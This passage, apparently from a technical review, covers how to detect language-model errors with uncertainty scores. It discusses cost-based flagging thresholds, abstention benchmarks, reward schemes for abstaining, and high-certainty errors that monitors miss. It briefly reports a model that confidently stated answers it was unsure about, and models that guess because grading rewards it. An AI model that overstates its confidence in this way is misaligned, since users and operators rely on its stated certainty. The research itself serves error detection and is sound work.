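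Recalibration can improve error detection if it uses information that the original score lacked, such as the topic. In the example with obscure topics, an operator could fit a separate conversion for each topic instead of a single one for all answers. The 700 confident answers on well-known topics would then get a confidence of 98.6%, and the 100 on obscure topics would get 70%. If the monitor flagged those 100 answers as well as the 200 uncertain ones, it would catch 130 of the 140 errors instead of 100, but raise 70 more false alarms. AUROC would rise from 0.80 to 0.88.

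Changing the temperature of the token probabilities can also improve AUROC, because it changes the samples from which the monitor computes its score. Lamb and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on labelled questions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the AUROC of one version of semantic entropy rose from 0.569 at a temperature of 1 to 0.780 at the fitted temperature. Part of that rise could have come from changes in the answers being scored, since the model's final answer came from the same samples. But AUROC also rose, from 0.590 to 0.707, when the final answer came from greedy decoding, which temperature doesn't affect, so the fitted temperature had made the score itself more informative. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows that a higher temperature always increases a classifier's uncertainty but is not guaranteed to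 do so for whole sequences of tokens, so the effect needs to be measured on each new system.

Retraining a model can improve both its calibration and its error detection, but Igoe and colleagues found that only the better calibration carried over to new subjects. They trained Qwen3-30B on labelled hypotheses from three areas of biology, replacing its text output with a single probability. Its AUROC for telling true hypotheses from false ones rose to 0.820, from 0.661 for the original model without reasoning. They then repeated the training with one area left out and tested the model on that area. It kept 58% to 86% of the calibration improvement but essentially none of the AUROC improvement.

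## Setting the threshold and deciding when to abstain

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an answer about a drug dose has a 20% chance of being wrong, a nurse should check it, but a film recommendation with the same chance of error can go straight to the user.

### The cost rule

Let C_miss be the cost of passing a wrong answer and C_FA the cost of flagging a correct one, each compared with making the right decision about that answer. If an answer with score s has probability P(error | s) of being wrong, flagging it has an expected cost of C_FA·(1 − P) and passing it C_miss·P. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

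P(error | s) > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag every answer with more than a 1/11, or 9.1%, chance of being wrong. If every flag triggers a human review that costs r and always finds any error, and an uncaught error costs M, then the false-alarm cost C_FA is r and the miss cost C_miss is M − r. The operator should then flag an answer when P, its probability of being wrong, exceeds r/M.

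The rule needs a probability of error, so calibration matters here even though it doesn't affect AUROC. With bell curves of equal spread, a formula does the conversion. Measure s in standard deviations above the average correct answer, and let π be the share of answers that are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong are

P / (1 − P) = π/(1 − π) · exp(d′s − d′²/2)

Setting these odds equal to C_FA/C_miss and solving for s gives the best threshold:

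s* = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[ (C_FA/C_miss) · (1 − π)/π ]

In the 1,000-answer example, d′ is 1.53 and π is 0.2. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, then s* = 0.77 + ln(0.1 × 4)/1.53 ≈ 0.17. The last column below uses the same weights.

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged (of 200) | Correct answers flagged (of 800) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1.28 (the original) | 120 | 80 | 880 |
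| 0.52 | 169 | 240 | 550 |
| 0.17 (the best) | 183 | 346 | 516 |
| −0.11 | 190 | 435 | 535 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 800 | 800 |

The original threshold would be best if a miss were about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. An answer at that threshold has a 35% chance of being wrong, far above the 9.1% at which flagging becomes worthwhile. The best threshold flags more than half of all answers and still lets 17 errors through, because the extra false alarms needed to catch them would outweigh the benefit. Total loss changes little near the best threshold, so a rough estimate of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm is usually good enough.

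If the two distributions differ in spread, a higher score doesn't always mean a higher chance of error. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1.5 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, the probability of error peaks at 3.6 units above the average score for correct answers and then falls. An operator with enough labelled answers can skip the bell curves, add up the losses at each possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the smallest total.

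### When errors are rare

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are. At the original threshold, 120 of the 200 flagged answers are wrong. Suppose we use the same monitor on a system that gets only 2% of answers wrong, and its hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore its d′ of 1.53, stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so only about one flag in nine is right.

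The best threshold also rises, from 0.17 to 1.80, with the cost ratio still at ten to one. At 1.80, the monitor catches about 8 of the 20 errors and flags 35 correct answers, for a total cost of 156. Leaving the threshold at 0.17 would bring the total cost to about 441, more than twice the 200 with no monitor. An operator can easily make this mistake by choosing the threshold on a test set of deliberately hard questions.

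The calculation assumes that the more accurate system's errors have the same spread of scores as the less accurate system's. The calibration example showed that the spread may differ, so the operator should re-estimate both the error rate and the hit rate after changing the model.

### Risk and coverage

When a system withholds every flagged answer, the threshold determines when it abstains. Researchers then usually describe its performance by coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write them as

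coverage = (C + E)/N and risk = E/(C + E)

where C and E are the numbers of correct and wrong answers given to N questions. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The example system has a risk of 20% at full coverage, 10% at 80% coverage, 5.2% at 59% and 2.7% at 38%.

The risk–coverage curve suits an operator who has promised users a maximum error rate, because it shows how many questions the system can answer within that limit. But the curve depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its uncertainty score. A model that is wrong 5% of the time and has a useless uncertainty score has a risk of 5% at any coverage. The example system has to withhold about four answers in ten to reach 5%, even though its score is much more informative. Comparing scores by their risk–coverage curves therefore makes sense only on the same set of answers.

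### Confidence targets

Anyone who grades a model also sets the relative penalties for wrong answers and abstentions, whether they mean to or not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual grading rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its rubric could rank an admission of ignorance below a fair response containing a hallucination.

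They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. This is the cost rule again. Withholding a correct answer forgoes 1 point and giving a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), so C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss) equals 1 − t. The cost ratio of ten to one corresponds to a target of 0.91, and ordinary grading to a target of 0.

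Under ordinary grading, the example model scores 800 if it answers everything and 720 if it withholds the answers flagged at the original threshold. Withholding them removes 120 errors but lowers the score by 80 points. With a penalty of 9 points per error, the model scores −1,000 if it answers everything, 0 at the original threshold, and about 300 at the best threshold for that penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want these targets in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches, because they expect developers to keep optimising for the tests that dominate leaderboards. They also want the instructions to state the target so that a model can adjust to it. Otherwise, a model that often abstains will score higher under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains will score higher under others.

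The arithmetic behind the incentive to guess is sound, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in today's models the incentive explains, since the paper has no experiment that isolates the effect of grading. The other half of the paper gives a separate reason for errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, its analysis implies that a model just after initial training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. New grading rules wouldn't supply the missing information, but they could make a model more likely to answer "I don't know."

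A model may also fail to follow the target. Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, trivia questions with targets of 0.65 and 0.85. Meeting these targets would mean getting fewer than 35% and 15% of its answers wrong, respectively. The model answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. They then trained versions of the model with rewards that penalised errors. When the penalty followed the stated target, raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions the model answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control version whose penalty did not depend on the target.

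### Whether failures to abstain come from the threshold

Models often answer questions that have no answer. They may be unable to recognise such questions, which is a failure of sensitivity, or their threshold for abstaining may be too high. In tests of this behaviour, a hit is an abstention on an unanswerable question, and a false alarm is an abstention on a question that the model should have answered.

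*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises or concerned events after the model's training. Others left out essential information, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much of a drug to give per dose. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted the background information from ordinary problems. They counted plain refusals, caveats and partial answers as abstentions. A language model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

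Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, lowering the hit rate by an average of 24% in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

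A model's hit rate can fall because it has become worse at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, which lowers d′, or because its threshold for abstaining has risen. Suppose a model abstains on 50% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, for a d′ of 1.64, and reasoning training lowers the hit rate to 38%. If the false-alarm rate also falls, to 2.6%, d′ is unchanged and only the threshold has moved. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, d′ has fallen to 1.34. Kirichenko and colleagues also report a decline in the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but F1 changes with the threshold too, so its decline could have either cause.

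The researchers also tested a system prompt that described when to abstain. It raised the hit rate of both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering the share of abstentions that were appropriate. This suggests that the models could recognise some of the questions they had been answering when they should have abstained. The researchers doubt, however, that a prompt can repair what they regard as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. They also found that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. But counting that doubt as abstention added false alarms, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to second-guess itself.

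*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the internals of five reasoning models as they worked on mathematics problems. The dataset's makers had made half of the problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. The models were prompted to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. On the rest, they either invented the missing fact or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

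The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. They also interrupted the models and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases that would have run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. An intervention that monitored the activations and encouraged abstention raised the hit rates to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

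These results show that the activations contained information about solvability that the models didn't use in their final answers. The models' own thresholds may not have been the only problem, because a probe trained on labelled examples produces a new score, which may be more informative than whatever determines the model's reply. The small loss of accuracy also leaves out some false alarms, because abstaining on a solvable problem that the model would have got wrong anyway doesn't lower accuracy.

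In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the score behind the reply more directly. Just before a model writes its first token, they took the highest raw score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The margin's sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer (positive) or abstain (negative) 97.6% of the time. Across ten models and three datasets, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

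If the margins followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.81 would mean a d′ of about 1.25. A model with that d′ that abstained on 73% of unanswerable questions would also abstain on about 26% of answerable ones. Its threshold would then be close to the midpoint, and moving it would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it suggests that low sensitivity was the main limit in these models. Consistent with this, the best remedy in the study was a better score, produced by a small network trained on the activations of selected model components. The network made 12.2 percentage points more correct decisions than the margin did, with 2.5 times fewer false alarms.

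### Moving the threshold alone

To separate the two causes properly, a test needs to know how strong the evidence is in each question. Dong and colleagues, whose comparison of gemma-2-9b with Phi-3.5-mini showed two models with similar sensitivity and opposite criteria, built such a test and called it FLIPACT. It asks whether using a tool is wise in a given situation. A humidifier, for instance, helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one. Each state is a whole number v with the goal at 0, and each tool moves it by a fixed amount m. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal:

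ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

The researchers fitted each model's share of "Yes" answers with the curve

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

where σ is the logistic function, the slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the criterion, the evidence at which the model says "Yes" half the time. They ran 1,880 questions on 44 open models. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size. The criterion was more idiosyncratic, and two releases of Mistral-Small-24B were on opposite sides of zero, at 2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion and reasoning turned off, 18 were reluctant to act. A few of those simply preferred the word "No".

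FLIPACT treats a warranted action as the signal, so the criterion c changes sign if withholding counts as the flag instead. On When2Call, the tool-calling benchmark used for the two-model comparison, gemma-2-9b's c is then −0.78, which means the model readily withholds action.

Dong and colleagues then tried to change the criterion without changing sensitivity by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. On When2Call, steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% and moved its converted criterion from −0.39 to 0.13. This result alone is weak evidence that sensitivity stays fixed, because the researchers chose only from steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value.

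In their second, stronger experiment, they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which put the shift into the models' weights. All four became more ready to act, though for one the shift fell just short of significance. None showed a significant change in sensitivity, but a further test could rule out a change in slope larger than 0.12 for only two. However, on the other benchmarks where the researchers could compute it, every model's area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.02 of its old value, which makes an undetected loss of sensitivity unlikely.

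The threshold should be set on the task where it will be used. A model's criterion on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with its criterion on When2Call. In a test of five models on five benchmarks, steering the models toward acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations. When the researchers chose the direction and strength of steering from fifty labelled examples of each benchmark, it fell in only one. On benchmarks with an answer token, adding a constant to that token's raw score worked just as well.

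FLIPACT concerns actions, and no one has yet run an equally controlled test on models that answer factual questions they should decline. The threshold can move without a change in sensitivity, but the tests with warnings about stakes showed that a prompt can change sensitivity too.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two widely used methods. R-Tuning first records which training questions the model answers correctly. It then trains the model to give the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had originally answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward for abstaining.

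The reward for abstaining determines how likely a model must be to be right before it should answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, answering with a probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1. If abstaining earns r, the model should therefore answer when p exceeds (1 + r)/2. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the usual choice of r = 0 fixes this threshold at 0.5. It instead varies the abstention reward with the share of the model's attempts at a question that succeed, from 1 if they all fail, through 0 if half succeed, to −1 if they all succeed. The break-even point is still 0.5, but the model gains more by choosing correctly between answering and abstaining.

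Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied r on multiple-choice medical questions. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-4B:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even p | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no option to abstain | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | 33% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 39% |
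| −0.25 | 0.38 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 36% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 18% |

The highest reward cut wrong answers by two-thirds but also lowered the share of correct answers by 19.5 percentage points. With a reward of 0, the model gave fewer wrong answers than before training, but its answers were no more reliable. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

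A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, shifted more abruptly from answering to abstaining. It never abstained at a reward of −0.5, but abstained on 78% of questions at 0 and on all of them at 0.3. The cost rule recommends roughly this behavior for a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Granite was right 47% of the time, and such a model with that accuracy should answer every question when the break-even point is 25% and none when it is 65%.

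Training can also push a model into abstaining when it shouldn't. In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the responses with above-average rewards. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, the abstentions have the best reward in the group. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups dominate early training and push the model into an "abstention trap", which prevents gains in accuracy. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question. Conversely, Jha and colleagues' Granite model almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics before training, so there were no abstentions to reinforce, and it still never abstained afterwards.

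*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A scoring rule may make honest abstention the best policy without ensuring that training reliably reaches it. The paper's fix resembles an earlier method that rewards the model for correct answers and for accurate statements of confidence. A model trained this way doesn't have to decide when to abstain, so the operator can still choose the threshold.

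Terven and colleagues compared training the model to abstain with training a separate selector to judge its answers. The selector was a copy of Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict whether an answer was right. The baseline was the original model's P(True), rescaled to be calibrated. On trivia questions, the selector raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. Averaged over the two confidence targets, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

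Higher coverage with lower risk is a sign of better sensitivity, since changing the threshold on the old score would normally have raised or lowered both. At the target of 0.65, coverage was about the same with either score, but risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 0.85, the baseline released 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector released about 21%, of which 11% were wrong. The reinforcement-learning experiments were inconclusive because results varied so much between training runs that none of the three changes the researchers tested showed a reliable benefit.

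The selector's threshold didn't carry over to new questions. On a set of real Google searches, its ranking improved, with AUROC rising from 0.648 to 0.787, but the system still scored worse than one that abstained on everything. At the target of 0.85, it answered 4.3% of the questions and got 34% of those wrong, more than twice the share the target allows. Its probabilities came from trivia questions and were too high for the new ones. Strict marking explains part of the shortfall. A human-reviewed check found that exact matching had marked 19 of 75 sampled responses from this set wrong when they were correct. Correcting these marks brought the score closer to zero but did not establish that it was positive.

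### How often frontier models abstain

Current figures for the leading models come mainly from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, the best score was 54 on a revised version that left out the questions that had become too easy.

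Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Carbon has the top net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained on or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and abstained on or partly answered only 10%, for a hallucination rate of about 69%.

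Fable scores higher than Carbon only when a wrong answer loses less than about half of what a correct one earns. With the 9-point penalty of a 0.9 target, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130.

These totals can't show whether Carbon is better at recognising its errors or only more cautious, because nobody knows how many of the withheld answers would have been right. The totals do imply that, to give Fable the same profile as Carbon, an operator would need a monitor that flags about 79% of Fable's wrong answers and only 14% of its correct ones, which takes a d′ of about 1.9. With a less informative score, matching Carbon's error rate would mean withholding more correct answers.

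The hallucination rate is a poor measure by itself because a model can lower it by abstaining on almost everything. Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the benchmark's earlier version.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results that suggest a change of threshold. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score (correct minus incorrect answers) is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. If the two models otherwise have the same knowledge, about half of the extra answers were correct. At that rate, the extra answers neither help nor hurt overall if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but an operator for whom errors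 do more harm would be better off if the model abstained.

A model's fluent answer can also hide its doubt. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

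## Finding the wrong answers that carry low uncertainty

AUROC doesn't show how many wrong answers have uncertainty scores similar to those of correct answers, so two systems with the same AUROC can raise very different numbers of false alarms while catching the same share of wrong answers.

### How hidden errors limit a monitor

Suppose that a share q of the wrong answers have exactly the same distribution of scores as the correct answers. Call them hidden errors, and call the other wrong answers visible. A hidden error has a higher score than a random correct answer half the time, and a visible one does so more often, with a probability of AUROC_visible. Weighting the two by how common they are gives

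AUROC = (1 − q) · AUROC_visible + q/2

If q = 0.3 and AUROC_visible = 0.95, the overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.15 = 0.815, slightly above semantic entropy's average of 0.79 in the *Nature* study.

An ordinary monitor, whose wrong answers all follow one bell curve with the same spread as the correct ones, has an AUROC of 0.815 when d′ is 1.27. For the monitor with hidden errors, the hit rate at a false-alarm rate F is

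H = (1 − q) · Φ(z(F) + d′_visible) + q · F

The last term is q · F because the monitor flags hidden errors at the same rate as correct answers. An AUROC_visible of 0.95 corresponds to a d′_visible of 2.33, which gives these hit rates:

| Correct answers flagged | Errors caught, ordinary monitor | Errors caught, 30% of errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 54% |
| 10% | 49% | 63% |
| 30% | 77% | 76% |
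| 50% | 90% | 84% |
| 65% | 95% | 89% |
| 83% | 99% | 95% |

An operator who tolerates few false alarms would prefer the monitor with hidden errors, because its visible errors stand out more clearly. The ordinary monitor becomes the better choice as the false-alarm rate approaches 30%. To catch 95% of errors, the ordinary monitor flags 65% of correct answers and the monitor with hidden errors flags about 83%. In the running example of 200 wrong and 800 correct answers, that means about 518 false alarms against 667. By then the monitor with hidden errors has caught practically all of the 140 visible errors, and each further hidden error it catches brings about 13 more false alarms (800/60), which is no better than picking at random from the answers still unflagged.

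AUROC puts an upper limit on the hidden share, q. Since AUROC_visible can't exceed 1, q can't exceed 2(1 − AUROC). An AUROC of 0.79 is therefore compatible with any hidden share from zero to 42%.

### Whether measured scores fit this pattern

Psychologists have used the same model for memory. *Signal Detection Theory With Finite Mixture Distributions* (DeCarlo, 2002) proposed that people attend to only some of the words on a study list. In a later test, the words they ignored seem no more familiar than new ones, so the scores for old words are a mixture of two distributions. DeCarlo's equation has the same form as the hit-rate formula above, with ignored words in place of hidden errors. In an experiment that showed words for 50 to 400 milliseconds, the mixture fitted people's ratings much better than a model with equal spread.

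If wrong answers come from two separate groups, as the mixture assumes, their scores should vary more than those of correct answers, and the slope of the z-ROC (σ_C/σ_W) should be below 1. The z-ROC should also curve, but DeCarlo shows that it is nearly straight wherever hit and false-alarm rates lie between 2% and 98%. A model with no hidden group, in which the scores of wrong answers follow a wider bell curve than those of correct answers, therefore fits most data about equally well. Ashby, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also notes that mixture and single-process models predict similar ROC curves. A slope below 1 therefore can't confirm the simple mixture, although a slope above 1 is evidence against it.

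Cacioli's corrected data, at a temperature of 1, give the following ratios of the spread of wrong answers' scores to the spread of correct answers' scores. The mixture requires a ratio above 1.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The simple mixture clearly fits only the base model on both question sets. A mixture in which roughly 8% of that model's errors are hidden would reproduce both its slope and its AUROC on TriviaQA, but so would a wider bell curve with no hidden errors. The simple mixture is wrong for the tuned Llama model and Mistral, but they may still make hidden errors. The scores of their correct answers could vary widely for another reason, such as differences in how many wordings each answer allows, and that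 variation could mask them.

Grading mistakes can also look like hidden errors. Correct answers that a grader rejects at random still have the uncertainty scores of correct answers, so they fit the mixture's description of hidden errors. Cacioli's original grader rejected enough correct answers to create a large group of hidden errors that didn't exist.

A more direct test sorts errors by whether they repeat. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected a model's greedy answer to each question and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question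 type.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The low figures for semantic entropy are almost guaranteed, since it measures variation and the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. The other two rows are better evidence because their scores don't use repeated samples. Token probability lost most of its advantage over chance on these errors, while P(True) kept more of its advantage, reaching 0.68 to 0.75 on trivia. P(True) can therefore still partly detect some errors that sampling can't reveal.

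Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They found that as model size increased, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A monitor based on sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

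*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) avoids the circularity by selecting answers on one score and testing another. It looked only at answers with an average probability of at least 0.95. Within that group, agreement between samples separated wrong answers from right ones hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Token entropy did better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732 respectively. More than 68% of the tuned models' confident errors persisted through ten resamplings.

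Entropy can help here because, unlike the top token's probability, it depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and another has the remaining 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 nats. If a hundred tokens share that 0.05 equally, the entropy is 0.43 nats. Ten samples would seldom reveal the difference. An answer is therefore "low-uncertainty" only relative to a particular score, and a second score that takes little compute may catch some of the errors that the first one misses.

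### Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer

Models sometimes give confident wrong answers about facts they state correctly when prompted differently. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) isolated these errors. Both tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

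To check whether a model knew an answer, the researchers gave it three example questions with answers and asked the test question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. All six answers had to match the reference exactly. In *HACK*, the base models passed this test on about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions. On nearly all the other questions, they got all six answers wrong.

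*HACK* then asked the models the known questions again with new prompts. Some prompts asked for accurate answers, some imitated ordinary users seeking help, and one described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The new prompts also contained one example question instead of three, so the new instructions may not have caused every changed answer.

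Giving the right answer six times is only indirect evidence that the model has stored the fact. Simhi and colleagues tested this by steering the model, which meant adding a vector to its activations that pointed from its typical state on wrong answers towards its typical state on right ones. The vector contains no new facts about the question, so it should help mainly where the model already has the knowledge. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had never answered correctly. This supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

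The researchers used three measures to identify high-certainty errors: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised the total number of certain wrong answers and uncertain correct ones, in a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. If the sample had kept the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, more errors would have counted as certain under the best threshold.

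*HACK* reports that 9% to 43% of the errors models made on questions they had passed the knowledge test for were high-certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. These percentages exclude questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, so they are not shares of all errors, let alone all answers. For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, about 5% of known questions produced an error, and 17.6% of those errors had a high first-token probability, which amounts to roughly 0.9% of known questions. The corresponding share on Natural Questions was about 3.6%.

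These percentages also don't establish that confident errors are a separate kind of error. Suppose there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and their uncertainty scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The best threshold is then the midpoint between the two means, and a share Φ(−d′/2) of the errors falls on the low-uncertainty side, where d′ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. That share is 28% for an AUROC of 0.80, and it rises from 9% to 43% as the AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.60, even with no separate group of confident errors.

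Simhi and colleagues tested whether these errors might be noise by checking whether they recur under a different prompt. If the high-certainty errors under one prompt were a random selection, they should seldom reappear under another. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of questions on both prompts' lists of such errors divided by the number on either. Errors with high first-token probability overlapped by 18% to 36% between the Alice-and-Bob prompt and one in a child's voice, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. The overlaps were smaller with semantic entropy, at 7% to 27%, but still well above chance.

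So the confident errors are not just noise, but an appendix to *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* suggests that much of their recurrence arises because a question that gets high or low certainty under one prompt tends to get the same under another. The errors with the *lowest* first-token probability also overlapped more than random sets did, by 10% to 29%. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% for the most certain errors, 18% for the least certain and 4% for random ones. The recurrence is still useful to an operator, because a confident error found once is likely to happen again.

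Gemma-2-27B's errors had certainty levels similar to or slightly higher than those of the 9-billion-parameter version. Instruction tuning made Mistral more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had at least 0.9. This comparison may overstate the harm from tuning, because a tuned model can also become more certain of its correct answers, and an operator would then move the threshold. With thresholds fitted to each model and certainty measured by first-token probability, the share of Mistral's errors that counted as certain rose after tuning from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA but fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on Natural Questions. With semantic entropy, the share rose from 11.2% to 22.8% on TriviaQA and from 20.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions.

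Methods that abstain when certainty is low did badly on these errors, as expected, because the errors were selected for high certainty. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, token probability, predictive entropy and a score based on the diversity of samples all left a considerable share of the errors unflagged, and the diversity score left the most. *HACK* proposes separately reporting the share of high-certainty errors on known questions that a method catches. Certainty-based methods that did well on errors in general scored much lower on this measure, and prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst.

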